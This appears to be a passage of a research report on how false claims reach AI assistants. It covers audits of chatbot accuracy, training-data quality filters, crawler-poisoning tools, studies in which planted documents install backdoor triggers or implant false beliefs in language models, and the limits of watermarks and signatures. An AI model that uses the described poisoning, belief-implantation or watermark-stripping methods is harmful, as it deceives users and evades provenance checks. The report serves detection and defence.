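The Decoder reports that the share of responses containing false claims in NewsGuard's regular audits rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the products gained web search. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, so about half of the apparent increase came from assistants answering questions they would once have refused. Correct debunks also rose, from about 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's definitions also matter, since the 40% "fail rate" in its June 2025 report combined false answers (28.5%) with non-responses (11.5%).

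The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence of grooming in a small controlled test. It argues that chatbots may refer to Kremlin-linked sites simply because credible sources haven't covered the topic.

The two explanations overlap. Grooming is what a propagandist is trying to do, and a data void is one reason it might work. An invented event always starts in a data void, because no honest reporter has written about it yet, so the Moldovan case fits both explanations. But they predict different errors. If training has changed a model, the model should repeat the claim even with web search off. If the cause is a data void, errors should be concentrated on new or obscure subjects and become rarer once good pages appear.

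Recent evidence mostly supports the view that assistants repeat false claims because of data voids. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas. The video had appeared less than two weeks before that article, so the tools almost certainly found the claims through search. Full Fact's corrections are also consistent with this explanation, but some models ignored its article on the Artemis picture, so missing pages don't explain every error.

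None of this rules out an effect on training. Wack and others found that including fact checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers, and false articles could plausibly make them worse. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of the Chinese-language press. NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions only in English, so they could not have detected such an effect.

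The dispute affects what developers should do, because cleaning training data will not help with a story that someone invents after training. To handle such a story, an assistant has to notice that its only sources are weak and tell the user. It needs a different protection against false claims it absorbed in training.

### Changing products and unknown causes

Unlike controlled tests of planted pages, audits can show how often real products present a false page, but only for the questions the auditor chose. They rarely reveal why an answer was wrong. The search engine may have returned no good page, the model may have ignored one, or the model may have learned the false claim in training.

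An assistant can cite a page that it didn't base its answer on. NPR mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an older Columbia Journalism Review test from early 2025, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the original source. Some tools invented links or cited copies on other sites, even though an ordinary Google search found each original within the first three results.

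The products also change while auditors are testing them. In Podqi's audit, the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. The Washington Post tested how often assistants cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site that one man controls. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes rates of 22% for ChatGPT and 75% for Copilot. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of another study, Google's AI switched from written summaries to plain links for election questions in private browsing mode.

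Companies may fix only the failures that an auditor reports. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Repeating those queries would make Bing look better, even if it still failed on similar ones. An auditor can avoid this by keeping some queries secret. The auditor can also learn more about what causes failures by saving the pages behind each answer and asking again with search switched off.

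Audits should include true claims as well as false ones. All 15 of NPR's stories were false, so its experiment couldn't detect excessive suspicion. Full Fact found one such error when Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Gemini repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its article.

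## Evidence from training data: filters, planted documents and source labels

A false claim that a model learns in training stays in the model until its developer trains it again, whereas an assistant that finds a false claim in a search may drop it when the next search finds a better page. Developers therefore have good reason to check text before training, but there are billions of pages, so they leave nearly all of the judging to quality filters.

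### How developers build a quality filter

FineWeb-Edu is a public training dataset that its developers selected from FineWeb, a larger collection of web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how they did it:

1. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, read 460,000 randomly chosen pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The developers trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, using 410,000 of the pages for training and 50,000 for testing.
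3. They ran the small model on all of FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens, and rounded its scores to whole numbers.
4. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the text.

The developers instructed Llama 3 to give pages points for suiting school subjects, for coherent writing and, at the top of the scale, for "detailed reasoning". No points depended on whether a page was true, who wrote it or when. The developers also told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages. A forgery like the AllocNet-T report might therefore score badly because it was too technical, not because it was fake.

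The filter works as its developers intended. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 57% of the questions on a school science test correctly, compared with 46% for a model trained on the same amount of FineWeb text. It was also better at predicting academic papers and worse at predicting Reddit posts. This suggests the filter removes much of the informal writing in which people report what they have seen.

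*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, describes a filter that learns from examples of good text. Its developers trained a classifier to tell good examples from random web pages, using about 200,000 of each. They then kept the 10% of web pages that most resembled the good examples.

The good examples were popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and entries from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes that collection as synthetic, so this filter favors pages that read like a language model's answers. The developers chose these examples because models trained on pages selected this way scored 41.0 on DCLM's main set of tests, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia articles served as the good examples.

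Both filters date from 2024 but are still relevant. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapts them to select training data in other languages.

### How style raises a page's score

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar classifiers rose by more than 0.4. FineWeb-Edu rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for about 6 or 7% of the pages.

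Some of the rewritten pages may have been better for teaching, since clear organization is one of the criteria. But Llama's scores also seem too high. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

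Style affects this classifier's output more than length does. Its underlying model processes at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so a forger cannot improve a document's score by adding another 17 pages.

Some developers use machine-written text as their main example of quality. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained one of their dataset's classifiers on 200,000 examples of good text. Of these, 190,000 were synthetic textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles, and the rest were web pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. A classifier trained this way may learn to prefer the even, well-organized prose that language models produce. GneissWeb combines it with other filters, including one that removes pages with poor readability scores, so convoluted writing also counts against a page.

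A filter can take factual errors into account if its developers design it to. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a filter for documents that combine text and images in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. They defined the best documents as "comprehensive, detail-enriched" and put documents with several factual errors one level lower. However, a language model wrote the examples for every level, including the errors. The filter may have learned to recognize errors that a model adds on request, which could look quite different from those in a careful fake.

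### Misleading text made for AI crawlers

Some website owners now deliberately give bad text to the crawlers that collect training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three of the tools that do this. Poison Fountain generates a new misleading document for every request, usually in the style of technical documentation. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages that make little sense.

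The researchers checked 158 of Poison Fountain's text documents by hand and found at least one defect, such as a false statement or broken logic, in 70% of them. One document reported on a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave to ordinary text from FineWeb. Both averages are far below the passing score of 3, so the classifier would probably reject most text of both kinds. DCLM's classifier made a clearer mistake, scoring 42.6% of the misleading text above its threshold but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

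Developers don't rely on a classifier alone. A complete pipeline also applies simple rules about language, punctuation and repetition, and it removes duplicates. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older dataset, and measured how much of each kind of text got through:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
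| Nepenthes (imitating web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's pipeline removes nearly everything, including almost 99% of the text in FineWeb, so its 0.1% pass rate for Poison Fountain's text is less impressive than it looks. For comparison, about 33% of ordinary English pages got through FineWeb's pipeline and 47% got through C4's. FineWeb's pipeline therefore removed Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary pages, while C4's removed both at about the same rate.

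The pipelines removed text because of its form. A rule requiring most words to contain a letter caused 97% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text, because technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols. The same rule removed genuine documentation even more often. Iocaine's pages failed mainly because they contained only titles, labels and links. Nepenthes's sentences have a normal mix of words and passed the simplest checks, but each pipeline removed most of them at a later stage. C4, for example, did so with a rule about punctuation at the ends of lines.

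None of the pipelines checked for errors. Of the 27 hand-checked documents that got through FineWeb's pipeline, 23 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of defective documents. Poison Fountain also generates computer code, and 93.6% of it passed a pipeline for code, compared with 95% of real code.

Some of this text has already reached training data. Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026, and Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. They didn't train a model on the misleading text, so its effect on a model's answers is unknown.

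### Planted documents and trigger phrases

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, as earlier research on planted documents had assumed. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models of four sizes from scratch, with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A few hundred planted documents were enough to affect every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

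The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. In further experiments, a trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. The number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the data.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would come to believe a false claim. A trigger phrase can be so rare that hardly any other document contains it, so nothing in the training data contradicts the planted documents. But a false claim about a well-known subject conflicts with every page that states the truth. Earlier work suggests that when training documents conflict, models tend to adopt the claim that appears more often. If so, an attacker might need more planted documents for a well-known subject than for an obscure one with few true pages.

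They also left open whether the gibberish would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the experiment with German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### False facts that survive questioning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested factual beliefs directly. For each of 24 false claims, they prepared a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. A language model then generated 40,000 documents that fitted the description, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, giving the finished model extra training on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

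The model used most of the false claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept to them even when the researchers said it had just learned something false and asked what it really believed. Four rounds of debate with another model, which pointed out contradictions, rarely changed its answers. Extra time to reason hardly helped either. Another model trained on the cake claim wrote that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F.

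Blatantly false claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Probes of a model's internal numbers could distinguish most of the implanted claims from true ones, but not the most plausible ones, which were invented recent events. The food-delivery hoax was plausible in the same way, so a model that learned it in training might be hard to correct.

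Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the false claims in the model's instructions instead of training the model on them. The model used the claims in its tasks but often gave them up when challenged. A false claim on a page that an assistant has just read may therefore be easier to correct than one it learned in training, although search results differ somewhat from instructions.

Variety made the training more effective. A diverse set of documents changed the model's behavior more broadly than paraphrases of one description did.

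The experiment doesn't show how many false pages on the open web would have this effect. Half of the documents in the extra training supported the false claim, a far higher share than any deceiver could reach on the web. If each of the 40,000 documents had 1,000 tokens, they would make up only about 0.0003% of FineWeb. A deceiver could certainly produce that many, since the Pravda network published far more in 2024, but the pages would also have to get past filters and compete with true ones.

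### Labels for sources

A model could treat sources differently if its training data showed where each document came from. In metadata conditioning, developers put a page's web address, or other facts about its origin, before the text during training. The model can then learn how text from an encyclopedia differs from text on a gossip forum. Developers can leave the addresses out near the end of training so that the model also works without them.

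Source-aware training gives each document an identifier and teaches the model to cite that identifier when it uses something from the document. A reader could then look up the source and check it. Both methods preserve information that ordinary training loses, but neither establishes which sources are right.

Models can learn what such labels mean. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports an early experiment in which models trained on statements with one of two artificial tags. One tag marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training data, and the other marked those that did not. When the models later trained on new statements, they learned more from those with the first tag.

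Slocum and colleagues found that varying how credible the sources of their synthetic documents seemed had little effect on what the model learned. This may be compatible with the earlier experiment, where the models could learn from the training data which tag went with reliable statements. A document's mere claim to come from a good journal offers no such evidence. If this explanation is right, developers need to assign the labels themselves and provide enough checked claims for the model to learn how reliable the documents with each label are.

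The address from which a crawler saved a page is a good candidate for a source label, because a forger can't change it by editing the text. But an address can expire and be bought by someone else. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that, for about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of one of two large image datasets. Trusted sites can also contain planted text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training data. A model trained to rely on text from Wikipedia's address might learn the manipulated text more readily. A label should therefore include the date on which the crawler saved the page, so that developers can find and remove text saved when someone had tampered with the site.

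### Counting origins instead of pages

Most pipelines already remove near-identical documents, which limits what a deceiver can gain by repeating a claim. GneissWeb's pipeline also removes passages of at least 50 tokens that repeat word for word, keeping only the first copy it finds in each part of the dataset. That copy may not be the first one published, so the pipeline may delete a passage from its original page and keep it on a page that copied it.

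These methods miss text that someone has reworded. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, removing duplicates eliminated most pages from one homemade crawler maze, because the maze reused the same few pages under many addresses. It eliminated only 16 of 525 pages from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which generate new text each time.

Deduplication by origin would instead group pages that come from the same publisher or derive from the same report, then limit each group's influence. If one publisher makes a claim on 500 pages and 20 independent publishers each contradict it on one page, the claim leads 25 to 1 by page count but trails 20 to 1 by publisher count.

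A training pipeline has all the pages at once, which helps it find those with a shared origin. It could look for sites with the same owner or advertising account, or for articles with the same unusual mistake. Text from Poison Fountain would still be hard to group, because the website owners who use the service pass crawlers' requests on to it, so its text can appear under many unrelated addresses.

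Removing too much text can also make models worse. FineWeb's developers tried keeping only one document per web address, which eliminated 71.5% of the tokens, and models trained on the remaining text did worse in tests. This mostly removed copies of the same page from different years, so it is weak evidence about grouping pages by origin. Still, it suggests that developers should consider giving related pages less weight before resorting to deletion. If they keep only one version of a page, they should prefer the latest, which may include a correction.

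### Weighting sources by their record

Developers already decide how often each kind of text appears in training, and they could base that decision partly on each source's record of accuracy. They would check old claims from each site against what people learned later, and use more text from sites that were usually right. The quality classifiers for FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and GneissWeb score the text of a page without using its site's record.

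DCLM tested a rough substitute, keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank. Models trained on these pages scored 26.1 in DCLM's tests, compared with 27.5 without the selection and 30.2 with the text classifier. Another test replaced a third of the training text with material from Wikipedia, books and similar sources. This raised scores for three older web datasets but lowered the score for DCLM's own dataset from 31.1 to 29.9.

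Developers who want high test scores therefore have little reason to replace text classifiers with measures of a site's standing. But many pages can link to an inaccurate site, and DCLM's tests cover subjects such as textbook knowledge, mathematics and common sense, which few people have a motive to lie about. To learn whether source records help, developers would need a different measure, such as how often the trained model repeats known hoaxes.

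A site's record would also have to be specific to a subject, and new sites have no record. Giving new sites a moderate weight would keep some local and first-hand reports in the data without letting a stranger dominate a subject by creating a hundred sites.

### Billions of pages and no follow-up questions

A training pipeline can't question a source as Newton could, and it runs before users ask their questions. But it has more time and can compare more pages. A crawl from February 2026 could include the food-delivery post, articles that repeated it, the companies' denials and Newton's account of the hoax. Software that linked these pages could remove the post or label it as false. An ordinary quality filter might keep the post and remove the correction.

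Checking every claim in this way would be expensive and, for now, unreliable. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same rules that people had used to find defects in Poison Foundation's output. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the people. Stronger models were available in 2026 and would probably do better, but they would cost more to run on billions of pages. Developers could save such checks for the riskiest text, such as serious accusations that trace back to a single anonymous source.

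A developer can remove a bad page from an assistant's search results the same day, but removing it from the training data doesn't change models already trained on it. When a recent claim is still in dispute, leaving it out of training is often safer. An assistant can still find the page through search, see its address and date, and look for a reply.

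## Technical proof of origin: signatures, watermarks and archives

An address and a date help an assistant or a training pipeline judge a page only if they are hard to fake. Signatures, watermarks and archive copies provide evidence of origin that doesn't depend on how a text reads. Each establishes something narrow and is easy to overinterpret.

### Signed provenance records

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers called keys. A publisher keeps one private and uses it to compute a signature from a file. Anyone can use the other, which is public, to check that the signature belongs to that file, but nobody can use the public key to sign another file.

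C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses signatures to record where a file came from. Camera makers, photo editors and AI companies use it as follows:

1. The camera or program writes a record of what it did, for example that it took the picture or that an AI model generated it.
2. It adds a hash, a short fingerprint of the content that changes if anyone alters the content.
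3. It signs the record and attaches it to the file, along with a certificate in which another organisation confirms who owns the key.
4. Programs that edit the file later can add signed records of their own.

A reader's software checks the file by recomputing the hash, testing the signature and looking up the certificate's issuer in a list of trusted issuers. If all three checks pass, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the content since.

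A valid signature does not show that the content is true. A newspaper can sign an article that repeats a hoax, and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. Anyone can also get a key in their own name, so the software has to check that the signer is the supposed source. If the AllocNet-T report had carried a valid signature from an unknown company, the signature would not have been evidence that the report came from Uber.

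A signature from the right organisation is much better evidence of authenticity than detail in the text, because signing takes the organisation almost no effort, while an impostor has to steal its key.

The record is easy to lose, however. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to strip it. A stripped file looks like one that never had a record.

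Signed records suit plain text even less. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, rates them as fully reliable but notes that they need richer file formats. If someone copies a paragraph from a signed file into a web form, the copied text loses its record. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe a browser extension with over 140,000 users that offers fact-checkers a C2PA check for images but not for text. For text, it relies on AI detectors and databases of claims that others have already debunked.

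Two other kinds of signature are already common. An encrypted web connection (HTTPS) confirms that a page came from the domain in its address, but not who wrote it. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with a system called DKIM, which can help a reporter confirm that a leaked email was sent through a company's server and not altered afterward.

### How SynthID-Text marks its word choices

A text watermark stays with the words when someone copies them. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A model normally makes such choices with a random number, but SynthID-Text uses a secret key.

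For each new token, the software combines the key with the four tokens before it and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. The model then draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the one with the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. The full method repeats this over several rounds with new scores, like a knockout tournament.

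Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, the model writes "grey" unless both candidates it draws are "overcast", so "grey" has a 75% chance. After a different set of words the scores may be reversed, so over many sentences "grey" still appears half the time.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes each token's score and counts the ones. About half the tokens in an unmarked text will score 1. After a single tournament round, the expected share in a marked text is

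1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4,

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. For two equally likely words this gives 62.5%. If one word has a probability of 99%, as "Mathematica" might after "Newton's Principia", it gives only about 50.5%. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weak mark.

A longer text provides more evidence. The table assumes that every token was a choice between two equally likely words, and that the detector flags about 1% of unmarked texts:

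| Tokens | Expected ones, unmarked | Expected ones, marked | Ones needed for a flag | Marked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 62.5 | 62 | 58% |
| 200 | 100 | 125 | 117 | 89% |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | 224 | over 99% |

Editing weakens the mark quickly because each changed token also spoils the scores of the next four. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% (0.75⁵) of the tokens keep their original scores. A marked text of 400 tokens would then have about 212 scores of 1, and the detector would catch it only about 12% of the time. Rewriting only one paragraph does much less damage. Translation with an unmarked tool replaces every word and removes the mark completely.

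OpenAI has published test results for its own watermark, textGrain, which also uses the four preceding tokens. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but did substantially worse on mathematics. The 17% detection rate after a quarter of the words change is close to the 12% in the simplified example, although the two methods differ.

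Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how much of a watermark must survive editing for detection. For a 10,000-token text in which the most likely next token usually has a 90% probability, their formulas imply that roughly 1,000 tokens must keep textGrain's mark, compared with about 300 for an older method, Gumbel-max. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

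If a watermark survives editing, someone can add the word "not" to a marked answer and reverse its meaning, and the detector will still attribute the text to the model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a robust mark with a fragile one that breaks when the text is visibly changed. If the detector finds only the robust mark, somebody has probably altered the text.

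### False alarms

A company may advertise that its detector flags only 1% of unmarked texts. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text watermarks on 12 collections of unmarked text, with 1,000 random keys for each, and often found higher rates.

One cause is that a guaranteed false-alarm rate may hold only on average across keys, while a company uses a single key. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag it 10% of the time, the average rate is 1%, but a company using one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%. For textGrain, which Dao and colleagues rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average was close to the advertised rate. On any collection, at most 4.5% of keys had a rate above 1.5%, though some keys had more than double the advertised rate.

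The detector probably used for SynthID-Text has a more serious problem. No formula gives its threshold, so developers have to set it using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used ordinary web pages as the sample, the detector worked well on similar pages. On Python code, it exceeded the 1.5% limit with every key and flagged more than a third of the unmarked code on average. Google and Anthropic have not published the details of their detectors, so those may do better.

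A detector that catches every marked text gives a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of machine involvement if its false-alarm rate is 1%, but only 3 if the rate is one third. A company that accuses students or removes pages because of a flag should know how its detector performs on the kind of text it is checking. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, Dao and colleagues recommend testing at a much stricter threshold of 0.0025%. In their tests, textGrain still caught 99.9% of long marked passages at that level. This correction doesn't work for detectors that rely on a sample.

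### Labelling duties under Article 50

Companies have adopted text watermarks quickly because of the EU's AI Act. Providers have had to mark text, images, audio and video from new generative AI systems in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and from systems already on the market since 2 December (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

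The Act does not prescribe a technique. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has found no single method that meets the Act's standards, so it expects providers to combine several. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that haven't signed it must justify their own measures. Technical standards for marking are unfinished, as 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports.

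Organisations that publish AI output have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission describes an exemption for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, so a newspaper can publish a machine-written article without a label if an editor has checked it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, an exemption that might have covered the author of the food-delivery hoax. A missing label is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

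Anthropic now marks text from the Claude models it lists, including older ones, wherever it offers them. For some older models, unusual settings can make the mark unreliable. OpenAI marks ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the EU, but API customers elsewhere can turn marking on.

Few outsiders can check for these marks. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and news organisations. An assistant from another company would need separate access to each detector. Puccetti proposes a central service that would pass a text to every participating provider. This might be practical for the few pages behind an answer, but much less so for billions of training pages. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a watermark that anyone could verify with public information instead of the secret key.

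### What a missing mark implies

The value of a missing mark depends on how often a detector would find one on machine-written pages. That share is low if many pages come from older or unmarked models, or if people have edited the text. Suppose 24% of pages are machine-written, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages. If it finds a mark on only 10% of machine-written pages, the likelihood ratio of a missing mark is

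0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

in favour of human writing. The probability that a person wrote the page rises from 76% to 78%, which is hardly worth the check. The result changes a great deal with coverage:

| Machine-written pages on which the detector finds a mark | Chance that an unmarked page is human-written | Chance that a marked page is machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 76% |
| 50% | 86% | 94% |
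| 95% | 98% | 97% |

These are averages over all pages, and forgers don't behave like the average writer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and generate text without a watermark. If every forger does so, a missing watermark is no evidence against forgery, even when 95% of other machine-written pages carry one.

A detected mark is not evidence of deception either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person may carry a mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too little signal to detect, but a translation gets the full mark because Claude chooses every word. Penalizing marked pages would therefore penalize honest writers too, as would penalizing pages flagged by detectors that need no watermark.

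The significance of a missing signature depends on how often the supposed source signs its work. If a news agency signs 99% of its articles and impostors can't forge its signature, an article under its name is 100 times as likely to be unsigned if it is fake as if it is genuine. If only 2% of small local sites sign their pages, the same comparison gives a ratio of about 1.02, so a missing signature is practically no evidence of forgery. A system should therefore not apply the same penalty to all unsigned pages.

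### Archive copies and timestamps

When an archive's crawler saves a page, it records the address and the time. To date a text, a reader has to find the oldest copy with the same wording, not just the same address, because a page's content can change. If the archive's records are sound, that copy shows that the text was at that address by the recorded time. It does not show who wrote the text or exactly when, and whoever posted it could have copied it from somewhere else.

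Archived copies from before 2022 are especially useful because detail was still hard to fake then. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, an assistant could use a likelihood ratio of around 10 for a page archived in 2019 and around 1.09 for a page that appeared last week, even if the two look alike.

An archive copy from before 2022 shows only that a text predates easy AI generation. People forged documents and published mistakes before then too, and an old page can be out of date. Developers who trained only on old snapshots would also lose everything people have written since. Because crawlers miss many pages, the lack of an archive copy is weak evidence that a text is new.

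Private documents need another method, since no crawler can reach them. The owner can send a hash of the document to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time and never sees the document itself. If a real Uber engineer had done this in October 2024, he could later have proved that his report existed then. In January 2026, the hoaxer could not have obtained a timestamp dated October 2024. But the method only helps genuine sources who think to use it early, and a forger can still timestamp a fake and release it later.

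### Credentials for people

A website may want to know that an account belongs to a real person without learning who it is. A personhood credential is designed for this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person stores on a phone or computer.
3. When the person joins a website, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
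4. The device also generates a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site.

The code stops one person from opening many accounts on the same site, so nobody could open 1,024 accounts there so that one ends up with a perfect prediction record. A site could also tell that 50 reviews came from 50 credential holders. In a well-designed system, neither the sites nor the issuer can use the code to track a person across the web.

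The credential proves nothing about what its holder posts. A holder can paste in machine-written text, lie, or rent the account to someone else, and 50 credentialed people can repeat the same rumour. The food-delivery hoaxer could have had a valid credential. The system would have helped only if he had needed several accounts, or if the site had barred him from coming back under a new name.

### The case for wide adoption, and objections to it

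Wide adoption would help most with impersonation. If major publishers signed their pages, an assistant could confirm that a company had issued a statement. Watermarks would do little against determined forgers, but they could help developers find the large amount of machine-written text that nobody has tried to disguise. A developer could check crawled pages for its own watermark and avoid training a model on too much of the output of its earlier models.

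Critics worry that proof of origin will become a way to track people. A signed file can reveal its author, device or location, and a government could demand that every text carry a name. Proof of origin doesn't technically require any of this. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, and a newspaper can sign an article without naming its source. The concern is stronger for logging, another method Puccetti reviews, in which a provider stores generated text and compares later queries with it. Personhood credentials also require people to trust the issuer, which may collect sensitive data such as a passport or an iris scan at enrolment.

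Small publishers may lack the money or staff to manage signing keys. Publishing software could sign pages automatically, much as many web hosts now set up HTTPS for free. Until that is common, search engines and assistants can avoid most of the harm to these publishers by not counting a missing signature against a page unless its supposed source normally signs. They can still treat a valid signature as evidence for the page.

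Anonymous sources are a harder case, since a whistleblower can't sign a leak in his own name and a company won't sign it for him. He may still be able to offer a DKIM-signed email or an early timestamp, though either could help his employer identify him. A reporter can also check his identity privately and publish the story under the newspaper's signature. Readers must then rely on the reporter's judgement, because the signature proves only that the newspaper published it.

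## Source criticism: what historians, fact-checkers and published rules prescribe

A signature or an archive date can show where a text came from, but not whether to believe it. Historians have long had to judge texts whose authors they could not question, and they call their method source criticism. It suits AI systems, which usually can't question an author either.

### What historians ask of a document

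In *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, Bernheim (1903) divided source criticism into two parts. Historians first decide whether a source can count as historical testimony (external criticism), then use the sources that pass to establish what happened (internal criticism). The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos turned a similar division into practical questions in an 1898 handbook.

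Their external questions are who wrote a document, when, where and from what earlier material. They warned that a name on a document is never enough to establish who wrote it. In the 19th century, Vrain-Lucas sold the mathematician Michel Chasles forged letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. To test a document's origin, a historian compares its language and set phrases with those of genuine documents from the same time and place, and checks which events its author knew about.

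Forgers often gave themselves away with a modern word or the wrong formula. Language models make such slips rarer because they were trained on many genuine examples. An expert can still catch a forgery by looking for them, as the former engineer did with the AllocNet-T report.

The internal questions concern motive and competence. An author may lie for profit, to help a group, out of vanity, to please readers, or because an official form requires a certain statement. An honest author may still have been badly placed to observe the event, misunderstood it or written it down years later. Langlois and Seignobos gave no weight to a statement from someone who could not have known the fact.

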